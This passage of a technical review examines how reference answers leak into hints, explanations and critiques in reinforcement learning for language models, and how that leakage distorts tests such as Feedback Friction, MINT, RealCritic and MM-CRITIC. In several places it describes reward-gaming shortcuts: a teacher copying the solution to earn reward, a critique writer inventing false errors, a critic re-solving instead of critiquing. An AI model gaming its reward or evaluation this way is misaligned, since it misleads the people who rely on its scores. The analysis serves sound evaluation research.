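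Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, observed that when hints contained part of the solution, rewards rose quickly in training while accuracy on test problems stagnated. Their method, HINT, instead uses a one-sentence hint that a large model writes in advance from the problem and its answer. They prompt the model for the one insight a student is most likely to miss and, under the heading "No Spoilers", forbid it to include any part of the answer or the numbers used to calculate it.

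The solver, the model in training, sees the hint only after all eight of its attempts have failed. HINT then updates the solver as if it had written its new, hinted attempts without the hint. HINT gives less weight to updates that would change the solver's probabilities too much or too unevenly. The hint writer is never rewarded or trained. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

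| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 39.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% |
| Partial solutions as hints | 39.9% | 30.4% | 11.8% |
| One-sentence hints | 42.1% | 32.2% | 12.1% |
| One-sentence hints and weighted updates (HINT) | 42.9% | 33.8% | 12.8% |

The one-sentence hints did better than partial solutions for all three models, and the weighting added a little more.

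It is hard to tell what an individual hint contributes. In a printed example, the problem concerns numbers of the form *ma* + *nb*, and the hint asks how many positive integers can't be written that way. The solver had already used the formula for that count in its failed attempt. Its mistake was choosing values of *a* and *b* with a common factor, which the hint doesn't mention. The second attempt avoids this mistake and succeeds, perhaps by chance.

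### Rewarding hints that carry over

HiLL, short for Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning, trains the hint writer along with the solver. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, describe these steps:

1. The solver attempts each problem eight times. The hint writer gets involved only if every attempt fails.
2. The hint writer sees the problem, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
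3. A hint scores −0.2 if it reveals the final answer or key intermediate calculations, has the wrong format or makes the prompt too long.
4. The solver attempts the problem eight more times with each remaining hint.
5. The program scores the hints. The solver trains on the attempts made with the best one, and the hint writer trains on all four scores.

Let *x* be the problem, *h* the hint and *p* the share of the eight hinted attempts that succeed. The score of a valid hint is

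score = [1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸] × exp(−max(ρ, 0) / 0.3)

The first factor is the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures, which GRPO needs. The second, the transfer weight, depends on the hint reliance ρ. For each correct attempt *a*, the program calculates

[log π(*a* | *x*, *h*) − log π(*a* | *x*)] / (length of *a* in tokens)

and ρ is the average. It measures how much more probable the hint made the solver's correct solutions. A hint that performs the decisive step makes them much more probable, while one that suggests an approach the solver might have tried anyway changes little.

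Suppose one hint leads to four successes in eight attempts with a reliance of 0.2, and another leads to one success in eight with a reliance of 0.02. The first scores 0.99 × 0.51 = 0.51 and the second 0.66 × 0.94 = 0.61. HiLL therefore scores the second hint higher, even though it led to fewer successes, because those successes depended less on the hint being present.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with no hints at test time. It includes SAGE, from *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026). In SAGE, the solver writes its own hints from the reference solution and makes them more informative until an attempt succeeds. It gives no reward for hints that carry over.

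| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| SAGE | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the transfer weight | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The transfer weight added 0.9 and 1.5 points and kept reliance low throughout training. Without it, reliance climbed steadily. The gains are modest, and each HiLL training step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as a GRPO step.

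Xia and colleagues also prove that the solver's success rate without the hint is at least *p* × exp(−*R*), where *R* is the total reliance over the solution. The score instead uses the average reliance per token, so that long solutions aren't penalised for their length. A 500-token solution with an average reliance of only 0.02 has an *R* of 10. The proof then guarantees a success rate of only *p*/22,000, so the case for the transfer weight depends on the experiments.

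A hint can leak the answer and still score well enough to be kept, as an example printed by Xia and colleagues shows. The problem gives the four sides of a trapezoid and asks for the shorter diagonal, which is 25. HiLL's hint, which they present as an example of conceptual guidance, describes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and then places the result "just above 25". The hint writer's instructions forbade specific numerical values, and the penalty for revealing the answer should have applied.

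The score can also favour a hint that the solver ignores. If a solver succeeds in 5% of attempts, it will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Given a useless hint, it still has a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight attempts. If it does succeed, the hint didn't affect that success, so reliance on the hint is close to zero and the hint scores about 0.66, more than either hint in the example above.

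Wording affects reliance too. Introducing the hint with "Here is a hint to help you:" raised the measured reliance, because the solver then wrote phrases such as "Given the hint", which are unlikely without a hint.

### Rewarding explanations that a student might expect

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, apply a similar idea to full explanations. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teachers, developed at the company Sakana AI, see a problem and its solution and write the reasoning that connects them. A separate student model, which is not shown the solution beforehand, is used to score each explanation:

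reward = understanding − 3 × surprise

*Understanding* is the average log-probability the student assigns to the solution's tokens given the explanation. *Surprise* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, over the explanation's tokens, between the teacher's predictions given the solution and the student's predictions given only the problem. The researchers add 0.01 times the lowest log-probability to understanding and 0.01 times the highest divergence to surprise, so that a single very difficult token isn't averaged away.

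Like the test of successful corrections, the understanding term alone gives a very high score to an explanation that repeats the solution. To measure what each term contributes, Cetin and colleagues trained separate teachers and used the teachers' explanations to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives that model's average score on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

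| Explanations used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2% |
| From a teacher with the full reward | 49.5% |
| From a teacher without the surprise term | 34.1% |
| From a teacher without the lowest and highest values | 47.4% |
| Edited reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |

Without the surprise term, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation, and the model trained on the results did worse than with no training. This is the clearest evidence that rewarding a text only for helping the reader encourages leakage. It also shows that a penalty for surprising text can prevent the most blatant copying.

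The same reward can be used to select explanations without training the model that writes them. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had their teacher write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked them by reward. They then trained 16 models, one on the explanations at each rank. A model's performance correlated strongly with the rank of its training data (0.89). Training on the top-ranked explanations gave 90% of the improvement that training on the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning did.

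### From explanations to critiques

The methods tested on critiques used blind writers, while those whose writers saw the reference produced hints or explanations.

| Method | What the writer produces | Does it see the reference? | Basis for selection or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order rollouts | Critiques | No | Right verdict and successful revision |
| On-Policy Critique Distillation | Critiques | No | Successful revision and usefulness |
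| HINT | Hints | Yes | None for the writer |
| HiLL | Hints | Yes | Mixed results and low reliance |
| Reinforcement-Learned Teachers | Explanations | Yes | Student's understanding and low surprise |

None of these experiments rewarded a critique writer with access to the reference answer for producing text that would be plausible without that answer. DeepSeek-GRM's reinforcement learning avoided the issue by using no hints, and Context-CoT selected worked answers that suited its student model.

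Adapting the reward to critiques seems straightforward. The student would be the critic being trained, which sees the problem and the candidate solution. The reward would increase if the critique led to a correct revision. It would decrease if the critique's words were much more probable with the reference than without it, which is the comparison suggested earlier as a measure of leakage.

A writer could still leak the answer while earning this reward. The verdict is often a single word, so averaging over the whole critique can hide its surprise. Suppose a 200-token critique approves every step and then rejects the result, and the critic would have given the verdict "incorrect" a probability of 5%. The surprise is ln 20, or about 3, which averages 0.015 per token. HiLL's transfer weight would fall only from 1 to 0.95. The extra term for the highest divergence in Cetin and colleagues' reward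 would triple the penalty, from 0.045 to 0.135, but the benefit of a verdict that is always right might still outweigh it. Adding up the surprise at the verdict and at any corrected values, without dividing by the critique's length, would be stricter.

The writer could also make the verdict predictable by inventing an error, since "incorrect" is easy to predict after "Step 1 takes the percentage of the wrong amount". The false objection may also be more predictable than the real one. If the critic would raise it in one critique in ten, its negative log probability is 2.3 nats, compared with 6.9 for a true objection that the critic would find once in a thousand attempts. A reward for plausibility alone would therefore favour the false objection. Requiring a successful revision helps only if the reviser can't recover from bad advice.

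The student should, as when measuring leakage by probabilities, be about as capable as the critic and not have learned the writer's stock phrases. Cetin and colleagues used a fixed student and left joint training of both models for later work.

A heavier penalty for surprise would reduce leakage, but it would also discourage true objections that the critic rarely finds by itself, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. Xia and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the constant 0.3 in HiLL's score. A smaller constant, which penalises reliance on the hint more heavily, produced solutions that were more plausible without the hint, but the hints helped the solver solve fewer of the problems it had failed.

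## How does leakage distort tests that use critiques?

Leakage can also distort test results, even if nobody trains a critic on the critiques. Some tests give a model feedback on its wrong answers and measure how much it improves. If the feedback leaks the answer, the model looks better at using advice than it is. In other tests, a model writes critiques, and researchers score them by the corrections they lead to or by comparison with a reference critique. A reference critique written with the answer in view may contain claims that the critic had no way to reach, which can make a good critic look worse.

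### Feedback with the answer masked

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested whether models can make full use of good feedback. A solver attempts a problem, and if its answer is wrong, it receives feedback and tries again with all its earlier attempts in view. This continues for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter both with and without extended thinking. They received up to three kinds of feedback:

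- a bare statement that the answer is wrong
- comments by the solver model itself, written with the correct answer in view
- comments by GPT-4.1 mini, also written with the correct answer in view

For some tasks the feedback writer also had a worked solution. It was prompted to identify the wrong steps or explain how to reach the right answer "WITHOUT revealing the correct final answer". A program then searched the feedback for the answer and replaced any match with a placeholder, using different rules for different tasks.

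| Task | What the program masked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | The correct option's letter, in any format |
| Trivia questions | Every accepted name for the answer |
| Mathematics | The answer as a separate number or in a box |
| Five-digit multiplication | The answer and the partial products |
| Multiplication in base 16 | Only the final sum |

The solvers improved but did not reach the target, which is the accuracy of an ideal solver that uses all its feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% below it on AIME 2024 and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The paper gives no formula for the target, but the target is lower where the feedback was flawed.

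Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With comments from GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 percentage points (8 of 30 problems) higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

### What masking leaves in

In the shop problem, masked feedback might read: "The cut leaves 60, and 25% of 60 is 15, so the final price is MASKED." The solver only has to add 60 and 15. Jiang and colleagues hid the partial products in ordinary multiplication to prevent this, but they left the intermediate steps in their feedback on competition mathematics. A description such as "5 below the original price" would also pass the filter. In multiple-choice questions, the program hid the option's letter, but only the instruction to the writer guarded against revealing the option's wording.

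These leaks don't undermine the main finding. If some feedback nearly gives away the answer and solvers still fail, they are even worse at using feedback than the scores suggest. Multiplication in base 16 is an extreme case. In the printed example, a solver that saw everything except the final sum would have had only one addition left to do. No solver exceeded 20% on this task after ten rounds.

Leakage is a bigger problem for the comparison between kinds of feedback. Maverick could have solved its eight extra AIME problems because of better diagnosis of its errors or because of steps copied from the worked solution. Jiang and colleagues did not report how often feedback gave the answer away, or how solvers would do with the masked solution and no comments.

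Telling a solver only that its answer is wrong still reveals information from the answer key. On a question with four options, ruling out three leaves the correct one. Even a solver that guessed at random each time would get about 92% of its initial failures right within nine more attempts. The solvers did not exploit this fully, because they often kept choosing the same one or two wrong options. Still, Maverick's 96.5% on GPQA after ten rounds is weak evidence that it understood the feedback.

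### When the feedback is a rationalisation

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that Claude never solved. It attributed most of the failures to the solver's resistance to good feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The share it attributed to poor feedback varied greatly by task. The ranges below cover Claude with and without extended thinking.

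| Task | What the feedback writer had | Failures blamed on poor feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Worked solution | 0% |
| GPQA | Worked solution | 0% to 14% |
| TriviaQA | Final answer only | 25% to 28% |
| MMLU Pro | Final answer only | 28% to 31% |

The tasks differ in other ways too, but the pattern is consistent with a writer that has only the answer and must invent the reasons for it. In one legal question, a homeowner misses two premium payments before her house burns down, and according to the answer key, the insurer had an independent duty to pay. GPT-4.1 mini had the key, but its feedback stressed that the insurer's duty typically depends on premiums being paid on time, which led the solver away from the right option.

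A printed example of "resistance" may have the same cause. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, the solver answers wheat, which is wrong according to the key. According to the feedback, wheat became associated with the revolution later and the solver should look for an earlier cereal, but the feedback includes no evidence for this. Histories of the Green Revolution usually begin with the high-yielding wheat that Norman Borlaug bred in Mexico, so the solver had good reason to repeat its answer. The feedback reads like an argument made to fit the key. Masking the answer cannot fix this, because the answer never appears in the feedback.

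If invented objections are common in the critiques, they lower the solvers' scores, and the test overstates how stubborn the solvers are. Leaked steps cause the opposite error by raising the scores.

### Feedback with and without the solution

An earlier benchmark, MINT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), allows a direct comparison. It uses 586 selected tasks in reasoning, programming and a simulated household. The tested model has up to five turns to run code or propose a solution, and GPT-4 plays a user who comments on its progress. GPT-4's prompt has a space for the correct solution, with the request "please DO NOT disclose the correct solution to the assistant". By default, that space contains only "NOT GIVEN".

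In one experiment, Wang and colleagues filled it in. The first row of the table shows the share of tasks that GPT-3.5 solved without feedback, and the other rows show the change in percentage points.

| Feedback | Reasoning | Programming | Household tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 29.4% | 41.8% | 35.9% |
| "Good" or "bad" only | +2.2 | +0.7 | +6.0 | +2.7 |
| Comments written without the solution | +13.4 | +9.6 | +24.6 | +15.1 |
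| Comments written with the solution | +16.9 | +18.4 | −9.0 | +11.4 |

On average, GPT-4's comments helped less when it could see the solution, but the effect varied by task. Seeing the solution nearly doubled the benefit of feedback in programming and turned a large benefit into a loss in the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 became confused when GPT-3.5's first actions differed from the reference sequence. There are usually many ways to reach the same goal in a house, so this resembles a critique that rejects a valid method because the reference uses another.

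The gain in programming was 12 of 136 tasks. It may reflect better diagnosis, or GPT-4 may have disclosed parts of the solution despite being asked not to. Without a count of disclosures, we can't tell which explanation is right. Both versions of the prompt included the request not to disclose the solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the request had any effect.

Feedback can give away the answer even when its writer isn't shown the solution, because a strong model can solve the problem itself. In one printed exchange, apparently from the default setup, GPT-3.5 has to find the product of the three roots of *x*³ − 3*x* − 5 = 0, which is 5. It makes a sign error and gets −5, and GPT-4 approves this and tells it to submit. After the test marks the answer wrong, GPT-4 writes out the correct formula with the numbers filled in, (−1)³ × (−5)/1, so GPT-3.5 only has to evaluate it.

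When GPT-4 writes comments for a weaker model, part of that model's score measures GPT-4's ability to solve the problem, which distorts the test much as a leaked reference would. GPT-4 solved 69.5% of the tasks alone, nearly twice as many as GPT-3.5. Its score fell slightly, to 68.8%, when it received its own comments, which suggests that weaker models benefited partly from its greater skill. Greater skill can't be the whole explanation, because comments from CodeLlama-34B-Instruct, which solved far fewer tasks than GPT-3.5, still raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points.

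### Scoring a critique by its correction

*RealCritic* tests the critic instead of the recipient. One model writes both a critique and a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrections that reach the right answer. *RealCritic* does not score the critique separately.

A critic that could see the reference answer would easily earn this score, just as it would easily earn a reward for successful corrections. In the shop problem, the critique "Step 3 is wrong. The final price is 75, not 80", followed by a correction ending in 75, would get full marks, as the sound critique would.

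*RealCritic* avoids leakage by showing the critic only the problem and the candidate solution. Scores in this setup are far from perfect. Half the candidates are correct, so a critic that approved everything would score about 50%. GPT-4o averaged 55.1% over eight datasets, and the best model, o1-mini, averaged 65.6%. On a separate set containing only wrong solutions, three open models averaged between 37.5% and 41.5%.

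A critic without the reference can still take a shortcut by ignoring the candidate, solving the problem afresh and presenting its own solution as a correction. The designers wrote a prompt to check whether a critic solves the problem before criticising the candidate, or names an error but works around it instead of fixing it. Expert annotators found that 98 of 100 sampled critiques followed the rules, so the designers left the check optional. With 100 samples, the true rate of violations could be as high as about 7%. The check would also miss a model that works out the answer in hidden reasoning and then writes its critique in the required order.

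Scoring corrections is still stricter than scoring verdicts. To show this, the designers asked science and engineering graduate students to assess critiques from CriticBench, an older benchmark that scores verdicts. Of the critiques, 81.3% reached the right verdict, but the students judged nearly a third of those with the right verdict low quality, for instance because they missed the real error.

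The students had read the reference solution first. This helped them recognise errors that a critique had missed, but it may also have made them more forgiving of critiques that stated a result without deriving it. Their criteria were also lenient towards critiques that approved a wrong solution. Such a critique counted as low quality only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so one whose analysis supported the wrong verdict could pass as high quality.

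### Reference critiques as a marking standard

Many critiques don't lead to a correction that a program can check, so some benchmarks compare them with reference critiques. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that work with both images and text. GPT-4o writes a reference critique for each of 4,471 answers. It sees the correct or reference answer in its prompt and isn't instructed to hide it. GPT-4.1 then judges the tested critic's text against the reference critique, which counts as 8 out of 10. A better critique can score higher.

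The tested critic doesn't see the reference answer, but the benchmark compares its critiques with ones written by a model that did. GPT-4o's own results give a rough idea of the difference. Its reference critiques count as 8 by definition. When it took the test without the answer, its critiques averaged 7.5 and its corrections of weaker answers averaged 5.98. The comparison is imperfect because the judge never scored the reference critiques, but it suggests that seeing the answer matters most when the critic has to supply a correction.

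A standard like this could penalise a sound critique that takes a different route, though in one printed case the judge did not do so. The question concerns a short Python program that turns a list into part of a web address, and the answer under review attributes an error to the first line. According to the reference critique, the program fails because of line 4. According to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's critique, the program runs but produces the wrong format, which fits the output quoted in the question. The judge gave Claude's critique a score of 9, on the grounds that both critiques "broadly cover the necessary points".

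Claude was probably right, so the high score is fair. But the judge missed the contradiction between the two critiques, so it's unclear how much the reference critique influences the scores. Length may matter more, since Zeng and colleagues found that longer critiques tended to score higher. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL wrote longer critiques than the 72-billion version and averaged 8.2, compared with 6.9 for the larger model, although their verdicts were almost equally accurate, at 82.9% and 83.4%.

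Zeng and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write reference critiques for part of the benchmark. The ranking of the five tested models stayed the same, and when Claude also replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge, only two adjacent models swapped places. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on GPT-4o's style. It doesn't show how seeing the answer affects the reference critiques, because that would require comparing them with critiques written without the answer. Zeng and colleagues describe a score of 8 as human level but give no human ratings of the reference critiques.

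An earlier method, MetaCritique, makes the comparison more explicit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, have GPT-4 write a reference answer and a reference critique, then split each critique into its smallest separate claims. They compute two scores:

- *Precision* is the share of the tested critique's claims that are true, judged with the help of the reference answer.
- *Recall* is the share of the reference critique's claims that the tested critique states or implies.

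The overall score is F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference critique for the shop problem makes five claims: the solution is wrong, step 3 is wrong, the cut leaves 60, the rise adds 15, and the final price is 75. Another sound critique rejects step 3 by a different calculation: "Multiplying by 0.75 and then by 1.25 gives 0.9375, so the final price is 93.75% of 80, which is 75." All its claims are true, but it covers only three of the five reference claims because it omits the 60 and the 15. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. A critique that only asserts "Step 3 is wrong. The final price is 75, not 80" covers the same three claims and also scores 0.75. This scoring penalises a critique for taking a different route and gives no credit for its derivation.

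This would happen even if the writer of the reference critique had not seen the answer, because any single critique follows only one route. If the writer has seen the answer, the reference critique may also include claims that no critic could reach without it.

Recall also favours long critiques. In Sun and colleagues' data, critiques by people contained 3.3 claims on average, while those by language models contained 8.1 and the reference critiques contained 7.0. An average human critique would therefore have a recall of about 0.47 even if every claim in it were true and matched one in the reference critique.

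Two postgraduate students gave GPT-4's reference answers an average of 6.51 out of 7 and its reference critiques 6.56. These ratings show that the references were good, but not that a critique has to resemble them to be good. Sun and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with human scores, but the human annotators calculated recall from the same reference critiques, so agreement between the two can't show whether those critiques are too narrow a standard.

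GPT-4 judged individual claims in language models' critiques more accurately when it was given a reference answer prepared in advance (88.0%) than when it had to write one in the same step (81.5%). Giving the judge an answer is less risky than giving the critic one, because the judge doesn't write the critiques being tested. But a wrong answer can still mislead the judge, as experiments with false references showed.

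### Controls a test should report

Several simple controls would show how much of a score depends on the reference answer. The invented figures below are for 100 problems that a solver got wrong on its first attempt.

| What the solver receives | Problems solved at the second attempt |
|---|---|
| "Your answer is wrong" | 20 |
| Critique written without the reference | 35 |
| Critique written with the reference, answer masked | 60 |
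| Masked reference solution, no critique | 55 |
| The bare answer | 95 |

Critiques written with access to the reference solution raise the number of solved problems to 60, from 35 with critiques written without it. The same model must write both sets of critiques, or the difference will also reflect how skilled each model is. Researchers should also report results for each type of task, as MINT shows, because an average can hide a gain in one type and a loss in another.

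The last row, answer only, shows how often the solver accepts a correct answer without any explanation. If it fails here, better explanations may not help, because the solver is rejecting the answer itself or failing to copy it. The masked solution is a useful addition. In this example, it accounts for 55 of the 60 problems solved with the informed critique, so the critic's comments on the solver's errors seem to add little.

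Researchers should report how much of the feedback still gives away the answer after masking, and state what they count as giving it away, as Cupiał and colleagues did for their teacher model. In tests with several rounds, they should report the rate for each round, because the model writing the feedback may become more explicit after seeing repeated failures. Excluding leaking feedback would bias the results, since leaks may occur mostly on the hardest problems. A fairer method is to rewrite that feedback without the leak and test the solver again on the same problems.

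These controls must be adapted for tests that score critiques. For a test based on corrections, researchers can give the critique to a separate, weaker model and compare its corrections with those it makes after seeing only the critic's final answer. For a test based on reference critiques, they can compare the score of a bare assertion of the correct answer with that of a sound critique that uses a different method from the reference critique. If the assertion scores as well as the sound critique, the test rewards knowledge of the answer rather than the quality of the criticism.
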